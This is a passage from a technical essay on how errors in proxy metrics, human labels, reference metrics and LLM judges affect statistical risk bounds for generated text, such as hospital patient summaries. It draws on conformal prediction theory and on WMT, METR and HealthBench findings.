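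These papers present the result as reassuring, which it is for careless annotators, but it largely follows from the formula because random flips must raise a low error rate. The experiments did not test one-sided mistakes, such as those of a labeller that tends to accept false claims because they sound plausible. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias could make the threshold too permissive. For some of their tasks, a language model supplied the labels, and one human reviewer agreed with 86% of those checked. Whether the guarantee holds for human judgements depends on the direction of the disagreements in the other 14%.

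### Noise in graded scores

With graded losses, errors can cancel. Suppose each proxy loss equals the target loss plus noise that averages zero for every output. The metric gap is then zero, and a bound on the proxy's mean is a valid bound on the target's mean. The noise spreads the losses out, so a bound that uses their standard deviation becomes somewhat looser. If the proxy losses still lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin does not change. A hospital that only wants to limit the mean can tolerate a very noisy metric if the noise averages zero in this way.

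Other measures of risk depend on the whole distribution, and noise changes its shape. Suppose 88% of summaries have a target loss of 0 and the other 12% have 0.5. A metric scores the good summaries correctly but gives half of the bad ones a loss of 0.2 and the other half 0.8.

| Risk measure | Target loss | Proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| VaR at 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| CVaR at 90% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
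| Gini coefficient | 0.88 | 0.92 |

VaR falls because some of the bad summaries now get fairly good scores, and one of them is at the 90% point. With other distributions, the same kind of noise would raise VaR. A bound on VaR can therefore fail even when the metric is right on average for each output.

For CVaR and the Gini coefficient, noise of this kind can only raise the value or leave it unchanged. CVaR at level β is the smallest value, over all t, of

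t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / (1 − β)

The function max(loss − t, 0) is convex (its graph never bends downwards), so by Jensen's inequality, adding zero-mean noise to the loss cannot lower the function's average. The numerator of the Gini coefficient is an average absolute difference, which is also convex, and the denominator depends only on the mean, which the noise does not change. Limits on these two measures therefore remain valid, but they can be far too high. If every patient's summary has a target loss of exactly 0.2 and the metric gives 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.25, which would wrongly suggest to the hospital that patients are treated unequally.

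If a metric is too harsh and adds a positive constant c to every loss, the mean, VaR and CVaR each rise by c. Limits on them become stricter, so a bound on the mean is still safe. But the Gini coefficient shrinks by the factor mean/(mean + c), so a bound on it can be lower than the true inequality.

### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Statisticians have worked out much of this theory for *conformal prediction*. A conformal method outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. It scores each labelled calibration example by how badly the label fits the model's prediction, then takes roughly the 1 − α quantile of these scores as a cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off. Wrong calibration labels can make the cut-off too high or too low.

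In the first version of *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, the best-known paper on the subject, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from single annotators. These labels differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on some 5% of images. The prediction sets were meant to contain the majority's label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time. The researchers optimistically concluded that correction was unnecessary except for "pathological data distributions or noise sources".

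The published version has a more cautious title and a narrower claim. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, say that the guarantee survives when the noise is dispersive, meaning that it makes the labels more variable. Their main theorem gives the condition. Let s be the score of a new example with its true label and s̃ its score with the noisy label. If P(s̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(s ≤ t) for every t, then the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. For the cut-off q computed from noisy labels,

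P(s ≤ q) ≥ P(s̃ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The first inequality is the condition itself, and the second is the usual conformal guarantee applied to noisy labels.

The same reasoning works for risk bounds on generated text. If, for every level x, at least as many outputs have a proxy loss above x as have a target loss above x, then the proxy's mean, VaR and CVaR are all at least as high as the target's. Upper bounds on them therefore also hold for the target. This condition is easier to satisfy than the one Quach and colleagues suggested, which requires the proxy loss to be at least as high as the target loss on every output. It allows a metric to miss some failures if it raises enough equally severe false alarms on other outputs. But to check the condition, the hospital would need the distribution of the target loss. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, since nobody has the scores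 for the true labels.

The theory also extends to risk control. If a numerical label has zero-mean noise and the loss is a smooth convex function of the label, a limit on the noisy risk also limits the true risk. With squared error, for example, the noisy risk exceeds the true risk by the variance of the noise. In an experiment on listing the objects in photographs, the share of missed objects stayed within its limit even though individual annotators missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image on average.

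In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, noise that always pushed values upwards broke the guarantee by making the prediction intervals cover too few true values, though not when the model was trained on clean data. Contractive noise, which moves each value towards the average, also made the intervals too narrow. This resembles the behaviour of the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, which often gave middling scores to answers that people had rated worst. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, there is some scoring function for which coverage is lower than with clean labels. They call such cases adversarial, but a metric that overlooks the same things as the model it grades could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

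*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) calculates how much label errors change coverage. The coverage for each class is at least 1 − α + Δ, where Δ is the share of examples truly in the class that score below the cut-off, minus the same share among examples labelled as that class, averaged over calibration samples. If Δ is positive, the prediction sets are too cautious, and if it is negative, coverage can fall below the guaranteed 1 − α.

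Sesia and colleagues show that Δ cannot be negative under two conditions. The first is that labelling mistakes depend only on the true class. The second is that examples from a class tend to get lower scores for that class than other examples do. They say it is unclear how to check the second condition in practice. For generated text, the first looks like the bigger problem, because a judge is far more likely to miss a subtle failure than an obvious one. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) also relies on the first condition to recover the correct threshold from noisy labels and a known noise level.

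A rough estimate of the noise may not be enough to correct a bound safely. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025), noise in the calibration labels raised the cut-off and made the intervals too wide. The intervals stayed somewhat too wide when the correction assumed too little noise, and became too narrow when it assumed too much. A hospital that overestimates the noise in its metric could therefore replace a safe bound with an unsafe one.

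### Rare, severe failures

Tail bounds are meant for cases where a system does serious harm, which is also where a metric's errors distort the bound most. Suppose 98% of summaries have a target loss of 0.1, and the metric scores them correctly. The other 2% contain a dangerous drug error and have a target loss of 1, but the metric also scores them 0.1.

This metric is excellent by the usual standards, since it is right 98% of the time and its average error is 0.018. The mean loss is 0.118 for the target and 0.1 for the proxy, so a bound on the mean is only slightly off. But CVaR at 98% is 1 for the target loss and 0.1 for the proxy loss, and that gap of 0.9 is 50 times the gap between the means.

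If the scores are wrong by e on average, ignoring the direction of the errors, the mean can be off by at most e, while CVaR at level β can be off by as much as e/(1 − β), because it averages over only the worst 1 − β fraction of outputs. The factor 1/(1 − β) is 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The worst case occurs when all the errors are on the outputs in that tail.

Severe failures often look like ordinary text, so a proxy loss may miss them. One wrong drug name in a 100-word summary adds only about 0.01 to a ROUGE-L loss, while a faithful paraphrase may add much more. The tail of the proxy loss could then consist mostly of harmless paraphrases, with the dangerous summaries among those with the lowest losses. Also, because the scale stops at 1, an output with a target loss of 1 can't receive a higher proxy loss, so any error in its score understates its loss.

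Checking the metric against human ratings may not reveal the problem either. A random sample of 200 summaries would contain about four of the dangerous ones, and a metric that missed all four could still be right on 98% of the sample.

Einbinder and colleagues simulated a similar mistake in data with ten classes, corrupting 5% of the labels by swapping the rarest class with the most common one. Coverage fell below the 90% target, whereas spreading the same amount of noise evenly over the classes raised it to about 94%. They note that such mistakes are not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may label a rare abnormal case as normal.

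### A different scale for the same ranking

Suppose the proxy loss is the square of the target loss. The outputs rank in the same order on both scales, but an output with a target loss of 0.3 has a proxy loss of 0.09. A hospital that sets α = 0.10 probably means to limit the average target loss to 0.10. Since the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, a limit of 0.10 on the mean proxy loss allows a mean target loss of up to √0.10, or about 0.32.

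If the hospital knew the exact relation, it could convert a limit on VaR exactly, because the same output defines the quantile on both scales. For example, a VaR of 0.09 on the squared scale is a VaR of 0.30 on the original scale. A limit on the mean can't be converted exactly, because outputs with different losses shift by different amounts.

A metric that ranks every output correctly can still rank prompts incorrectly by their mean loss. Suppose every summary from prompt A has a target loss of 0.3, while prompt B's summaries have a loss of 0 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest. B's mean target loss is lower, at 0.20 against 0.30. If the metric reports the square of the target loss, it keeps the summaries in the same order, but A's mean becomes 0.09 while B's stays at 0.20. With a risk limit of α = 0.10, a hospital could then certify A but not B. Only a linear rescaling is sure to preserve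 the order of the means, and α must be rescaled with it.

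## Human ratings, executable tests and reference-based metrics

To limit the metric gap, the hospital needs target losses for at least some of its summaries. Somebody has to decide what makes a summary bad. Each output is then judged by that standard through a doctor's rating, a test or a comparison with a reference, and all three methods produce errors.

### How people rate text

The simplest protocol is a Likert scale, on which raters grade each output, usually from 1 to 5. This gives each output an absolute score, but raters often disagree about it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports an average intraclass correlation of about 0.22 for SummEval, a set of news summaries that people graded on qualities such as coherence and relevance. So only about 22% of the variation between individual grades comes from differences between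 the summaries, and the rest comes from the raters and from chance.

Disagreement this large limits how well any metric can correlate with human grades. Even a metric that matched every summary's true average grade would correlate at only √0.22, or 0.47, with a single rater's grades. Averaging three raters' grades raises the reliability from 0.22 to 0.46, and it would take about 15 raters to reach 0.8.

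Raters can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. *LocQE* (2026) describes a sample of English–German business text in which the human translation beat the machine translation 61% of the time and lost 14%. Like pairwise judging by language models, such comparisons rank the outputs but don't measure how good either one is.

Error annotation is more detailed. Researchers developed much of it for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs annual shared evaluations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the two main protocols. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. A formula then generally deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors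 and their severity but not their category, then set a slider between 0 and 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". For 2026 the organisers adopted a version called *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which annotators judge several translations at once.

The meaning of a loss depends on how errors are weighted. WMT (2026) converts the errors marked by a program into a score out of 100 by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so four awkward phrases lower the score as much as one reversed meaning. On this scale, a patient summary with one major error, a wrong drug name, would score 90, a loss of 0.10. A system could name the wrong drug in every summary and still have a mean loss of 0.10. A hospital would do better to assign a loss of 1 to any summary that contains a major error.

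The conversion does limit the score's range, as the bounds require. WMT's score stops at 0, whereas a plain MQM total has no natural maximum because a longer text has room for more errors.

### Errors that annotators miss

Careful annotators find far more errors than hurried ones. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled professional translators, who used a protocol called RATE. The RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, but WMT's annotators found only 21% of the RATE errors. A separate set of ESA annotations covered 52% of the RATE errors, so the protocol alone can't explain the difference. Some of the extra errors may be trivial, since *Beyond Prompts* (2026) says RATE's lowest severity level covers "negligible or arguable" ones.

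Suppose a translation contains three errors and an annotator has an independent 21% chance of noticing each. The annotator would miss all three about half the time (0.79³ = 0.49) and record the translation as free of errors. A hospital that used these labels as its target loss would certify too many systems, and a better metric would not help because the labels themselves would be wrong.

Incomplete labels also distort tests of metrics. Two automatic error detectors in the same study covered between 33% and 44% of the RATE errors, more than WMT's annotators did. This does not prove that the detectors were better, because a detector can raise its coverage by marking more text. But anyone who tested them against WMT's labels would count some real errors as false alarms.

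Human ratings and metric scores may be based on different material. In the 2026 evaluation, 2,706 of 3,277 core documents came with a video or a screenshot, and annotators judged the translations against those. A metric that uses only the transcript can't detect when a translation contradicts the picture. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), who built machine-made reference translations for that evaluation, make this point in *In the Blind*. Similarly, a doctor who grades a summary without opening the patient's original message can judge whether it reads well but not whether it left out an allergy.

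### Whether the label measures what its name promises

Social scientists call this problem *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it is named after. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels that evaluators tend to conflate: a broad idea, such as harm; an explicit definition of that idea; the instrument that applies the definition; and the measurements that the instrument produces. For the hospital, these might be "a harmful summary", a written rule about which omissions and mistakes count, instructions for the doctors, and the doctors' labels. If the hospital skips the written rule, each doctor will use their own, and nobody will be able to tell whether two doctors disagree about the summary or about the meaning of harm.

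Researchers often seem to skip this step. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many aimed to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, and only about 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty. A certified bound would supply the missing statistical analysis, but it wouldn't fix a vague definition.

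In WMT's 2025 evaluation, some systems that had to translate into Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which contributed to the many translations that annotators scored below 10 out of 100. Many Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic, so a score near zero does not mean that readers would be unable to understand the text. The annotators were measuring whether the output met the request, which is a reasonable target.

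Even with a clear rule, some outputs have more than one defensible rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. Across 11 rating tasks, they found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen using the fuller ratings. People and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently, so forced choices hide some real agreement and create some accidental agreement.

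When ratings are indeterminate, the target risk may not be a single number. Suppose 5% of summaries are clearly harmful, and for another 10% a careful doctor could reasonably answer either way. The target risk is 5% if a summary fails only when no reasonable doctor would accept it, and 15% if one reasonable objection is enough. With α at 10%, the hospital can certify the system only under the first convention. Adding more doctors would not resolve this, because the question itself is ambiguous. The hospital has to choose a convention before it sees the results, and the stricter one seems right where patients' safety is at stake.

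### Executable tests

Generated code is easier to score reliably than other text because a program can run it and check what it does. The score does not depend on a reference's wording or a rater's judgment. Two different correct solutions both pass, and if the tests are sound, code that fails them is wrong.

A passed test is weaker evidence, because tests check only some inputs and some properties. A set of tests with poor coverage accepts bad programs, which makes the bound too low. Tests also sometimes reject good programs because they require a detail that wasn't in the instructions, which makes the bound too high.

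In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared tests with the judgement of software maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the maintainers' tests, but none of those that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

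In a larger METR study from 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. To allow for inconsistent reviewing, the researchers also showed the maintainers human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only about two-thirds of those. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Newer agents may well do better, but the tests would not show it, since they don't check for most of the problems the maintainers raised.

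Suppose 90% of a system's patches pass the tests, maintainers would reject half of those, and every patch that fails the tests is also unfit to merge. The proxy risk is 10%, and the target risk is 10% + 45% = 55%. In the terms used for judges, the tests have an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 10/55 ≈ 0.18. A bound based on the tests would be very tight but would miss more than four-fifths of the failures.

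Maintainability is a demanding target, though. If a user only needs a script to run once, passing good tests may be nearly all that matters, and the metric gap for the same scores would be much smaller.

### Comparing an output with a reference

Free text has no tests to run, so researchers often compare it with a reference that a person wrote. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the score is

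2L / (words in the output + words in the reference)

This is the F1 version, the harmonic mean of precision (L divided by the output's length) and recall (L divided by the reference's length). For example, the reference "Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery" has seven words.

| Output | Words | L | ROUGE-L | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop taking warfarin five days after surgery | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 0.14 |
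| Do not take warfarin in the five days leading up to your operation | 13 | 3 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

The output in the first row is dangerous because it would send the patient into surgery still taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The output's loss is one-fifth of the correct paraphrase's because it changes only one word. The paraphrase shares only "warfarin", "five" and "days" with the reference, and "take" doesn't match "taking".

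BLEU, the classic metric for translation, measures the proportion of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then combines the four proportions and penalises outputs that are too short. The correct paraphrase shares no sequence of three or four words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 unless the software smooths the counts. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, which gives some credit for different forms of the same word.

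Embedding metrics are designed to recognise synonyms. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives rare words more weight. Both metrics give credit for "operation" where the other text has "surgery", but they may also give credit for "after" where it has "before", because those two words appear in similar contexts. The dangerous summary can therefore still score too high.

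Trained metrics learn from human ratings. COMET-22 predicts the rating from the source, the translation and the reference, and was trained on scores that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, describes MetricX-25, which is built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some versions need no reference, an approach called quality estimation. A trained metric can learn that "after" is a serious mistake where "before" was right, as long as annotators noticed such mistakes in the training data, but it will also learn to overlook the mistakes they missed.

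References are becoming a weaker standard as systems improve. Lavie and colleagues found that human annotators' scores placed the English–Chinese reference translation only 11th to 13th out of 19 entries. On language pairs with such poor references, the agreement of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 with human judgments of which systems were better was lower by 0.15 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations available and that metrics don't account for this.

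Editing a model's output may produce a more useful reference than writing one from scratch. In the *LocQE* data, the references were final human edits of machine translations, and surface metrics tracked human ratings much better than in earlier work. A likely reason is that editors leave good wording alone, so most differences between the output and the reference are corrections. The hospital could have doctors correct the model's summaries. They would need to edit each prompt's outputs separately, because a reference edited from prompt A's summary would favour A's wording over B's.

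### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

*Meta-evaluation* means testing a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. At the system level, researchers average each system's scores and check whether the metric and the raters rank the systems in the same order. At the segment level, they check whether the two rank individual outputs in the same order. In WMT's recent data, these outputs are paragraph-like passages.

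A metric can be good at the system level and poor at the segment level, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose every output of system A is truly 2 points better on a 100-point scale than system B's output for the same input, and the metric adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points to each score. For a single input, the metric scores A's output higher only 53% of the time. Over 500 inputs, the noise in the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2/500), or about 1.3 points, and the metric ranks A first 94% of the time.

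WMT evaluates metrics at the system level with *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, the organisers resample the outputs to compute two p-values for the claim that one system is better, one from the human scores and one from the metric's. The accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between the two p-values. If the p-value is 0.02 from the human scores and 0.45 from the metric's, the metric's accuracy for that pair is 0.57, even though both sets of scores favour the same system.

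At the segment level, WMT uses *tie-calibrated accuracy*, which measures how often a metric matches human raters on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or whether they are tied. Most metrics rarely produce exact ties, so the organisers treat score differences below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that maximises the metric's accuracy.

Lavie and colleagues computed both for the 2025 evaluation. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

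| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
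| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained, with a reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Trained, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The language models ranked systems best, while simple comparisons with a reference ranked single outputs best. The organisers had not expected this, since trained metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest that the deliberately difficult sources, longer passages and wider range of languages may explain it, but say the result needs more analysis. COMET-22 also scored lower because some translation systems had been tuned to such metrics. Without those systems, its system-level figure rises to 0.770.

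The segment-level result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 worked without a reference. TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3, scored 0.499 without a reference. With one, it scored 0.549, only 0.009 below YiSi-1.

Ties probably matter too. Sentinel-src doesn't use the translation as input, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and is right only when the raters also scored them equally. Its 0.193 should therefore be close to the share of human ties. Guessing at random which translation is better, without ever declaring a tie, would be right for about half of the remaining pairs, or 0.40 of all pairs. Claude 4 scored lower, at 0.352. Since it ranked systems well, this seems more likely to be because it often gave several translations the same round score than because it was worse than chance at recognising good ones. Calibration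 can't break such ties, although it can turn small differences into ties.

Sentinel-cand beat GPT-4.1 at the segment level without using the source or the reference. A metric that can't measure whether the meaning is right can evidently reach 0.49 by scoring how the text reads, so the best metric's 0.558 is unimpressive.

The error-detection baselines at WMT 2026 were to include much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the subtitle of the metric-task findings as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That agrees with *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, which found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human ratings better than traditional neural metrics did, though again at the system level. WMT also added a task closer to certification, in which programs must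 identify translations with no errors.

Translation may be a poor guide to other kinds of text. Two good translations tend to share many words because the source largely fixes their content, but two good summaries may select different facts. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested metrics on the SummEval summaries and found average rank correlations with human ratings of about 0.17 for ROUGE-L, 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.51 for a prompted GPT-4. The language model was far ahead on individual outputs, the reverse of the WMT25 result. This comparison is probably more relevant to the hospital's summaries, even though the model is old.

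### What these statistics leave out

Good system-level agreement does little to support the hospital's bound, because the hospital computes the bound from the scores of one system's individual outputs, and the values of those scores matter as well as their order. Random noise in individual scores can be harmless to a bound on the mean, but it distorts a pass-or-fail loss that the hospital creates by applying a threshold to the score.

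Segment-level accuracy is closer to what a bound needs, but it too measures only order. Kanojia and colleagues show how far the levels can be off. They took the candidates that people had rated best for 1,409 paragraphs in the WMT25 data and looked up their automatic scores. Here each average is also converted to a loss between 0 and 1:

| Score | Average for the best-rated translations | Loss |
|---|---|---|
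| Human ESA (0 to 100) | 94.2 | 0.06 |
| MetricX-24 (0 to 25, lower is better) | 6.13 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi-XL (0 to 1) | 0.638 | 0.36 |
| xCOMET-XL (0 to 1) | 0.517 | 0.48 |

Even these translations would fail a limit of 0.10 under each of the three metrics. The researchers picked them for their high human scores, which makes the human average somewhat too favorable, but that can hardly explain a difference of 0.19 or more.

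No single conversion would fix the scale either. Human raters scored the Czech–German translations higher than the English–Estonian ones (98.7 versus 88.9), but xCOMET-XL scored them lower (0.446 versus 0.564). A correction the hospital worked out for one language, or one kind of patient message, could be wrong for another.

A statistically significant difference in BLEU scores can create false confidence that two systems differ in quality. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but that the difference must reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly in the same direction.

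For tail risks, a metric mainly needs to detect the worst outputs. Lavie and colleagues tested this on translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1 for detecting these failures. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that were correct. They used the human scores to choose the cut-offs, so the results are optimistic.

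| English into | Second human annotator | GPT-4.1 | YiSi-1 | Sentinel-src |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 47% | 8% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 43% | 26% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 11% | 13% |

YiSi-1 had the highest segment-level accuracy, but GPT-4.1 was better at detecting disastrous outputs in all four languages. A hospital that chose its metric by segment-level accuracy would therefore pick YiSi-1, the weaker of the two for a tail bound.

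The Arabic figures look high for every metric, but Sentinel-src reached 76% without using the translations. If about 61% of the translations were failures, flagging every translation would also give 76%. In Russian, where such failures appear to be rare, even two people hardly agreed on which translations had failed. A hospital that wanted to certify a limit on rare, disastrous errors would have trouble getting reliable labels, let alone a reliable metric.

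Reference-free metrics can miss even obvious failures. Kanojia and colleagues used two of them to pick the best of up to 26 translations of each document. For 54 of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, the selected translation was in another language, nearly always Russian. The metrics scored this fluent text higher than correct Kazakh. In 2025, systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script also got through automatic filtering to the human evaluation because no metric had flagged a major problem. In the announcement *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) promised that people would evaluate every system in 2026, with no automatic filtering beforehand.

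The best metric for ranking translations can also differ from the best one for detecting errors. *Beyond Prompts* compared several prompted language models against RATE annotations. GEMBA-ESA ranked translations correctly 60.7% of the time and found 39% of the severe errors. ESA-AE ranked slightly worse, at 59.3%, but found 48%. ESA-AE is therefore the better choice for a bound on severe errors, although it still misses more than half of them.

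To find out whether a metric can support a bound, a hospital should therefore measure two other things for each prompt: the average difference between the doctors' losses and the metric's, and the share of the summaries doctors rated worst that the metric also scored badly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) takes a related approach and compares metrics by how much human labelling they save. A metric with a large but steady error could do well on that test, because a few labels are enough to measure a constant error.

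## Language models as judges

GPT-4.1 caught more of the disastrous translations than YiSi-1 did, although it had no reference translation to compare them with. A language model judge needs only instructions, so a hospital can describe in ordinary words what makes a summary bad and apply that description to any text. Zheng and colleagues made the approach popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues' judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

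### Four ways to get a loss

In single grading, the judge receives the patient's message and one summary and returns a grade, say from 1 to 10. The hospital can convert a grade g into a loss of (10 − g)/9, or count every grade below 6 as a failure.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two summaries and picks one or declares a tie. To turn this into a loss, the hospital has to choose a fixed opponent. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, for example, compares every model's answers with those of the same early version of GPT-4. If a defeat counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 0, a mean loss of 0.30 means that the system wins more often than it loses, but it doesn't measure how many of the system's outputs are harmful.

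A judge can also grade against a reference and recognise paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses, such as the correct warfarin instruction worded differently. But if the reference names amoxicillin by mistake, the judge may reject a summary that names the right drug.

A rubric splits the question into specific items, such as "names the right drug". The judge checks each item separately and a program adds up the points. *RubricsTree*, which grades health assistants in this way, compared it with a judge that scored each answer as a whole. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports agreement with a panel of six clinical experts as Cohen's κ:

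κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The rubric raised κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, from 0.43 to 0.79. Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. Smaller questions probably leave less room for the judge and the clinicians to interpret them differently.

### One rubric item, from prompt to number

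The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapts 79 of these conversations for Japan. In one of them, a user describes acute chest pain. One of its 25 criteria, worth 9 points, is that the response tells the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number.

The judge receives the conversation, the response and this one criterion with its points. It answers "met" or "not met", which a program converts to 9 or 0. The program repeats this for the other criteria, some of which carry negative points for errors. It then adds up the points and divides them by the highest possible total. The loss is one minus the result. If the positive criteria added up to 100 points and the response earned 60 on the other criteria, meeting this one would lower the loss from 0.40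 to 0.31.

A mistake in the rubric directly affects the loss. In Hisada and colleagues' plain machine translation of the original rubric, one criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses met it, while 48 met the version adapted for Japan. One response from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translation and 0.84 under the adapted rubric, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts differed. Some of the original rubrics also contained mistakes. One deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

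Negative points can push a case's score below 0 and its loss above 1, because HealthBench clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. A hospital would need to clip or rescale each case's loss before using risk bounds that require losses between 0 and 1. Positive points can also offset a dangerous error, much as a wrong drug name lowers a text's score by only 10 points out of 100 on WMT's scale.

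### Order and repetition

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on which one comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges for this on MT-Bench by swapping the answers and asking again. An unbiased judge would favour the first position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19.2.

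Position bias varies with the material as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of SummEval summaries, it chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and in 794 of those it chose the second. For the three small models tested as judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers led to contradictory verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs.

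When a judge compares two summaries, averaging its verdicts over both orders cancels any constant preference for one position. Judges that grade one summary at a time have no such preference, but in both formats a judge can give different verdicts on identical input, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A likely reason is that cloud services process many users' requests together, which changes how the hardware rounds numbers.

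In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for the least stable judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so most of its verdicts were the same in all ten runs and a few were close to random. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of verdicts on unchanged rubric items differed when they regraded the same response. For a case with 25 items, that is nearly two changed verdicts per regrading.

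Such variation largely averages out, so it would barely change a bound on mean loss. Gemini's sets of top-ranked models were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable but had the largest position bias.

### Length and presentation

Good answers are often long, well organised and supported by sources, so a judge may treat these features as signs of quality even when they add nothing. Researchers measure this by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing its presentation.

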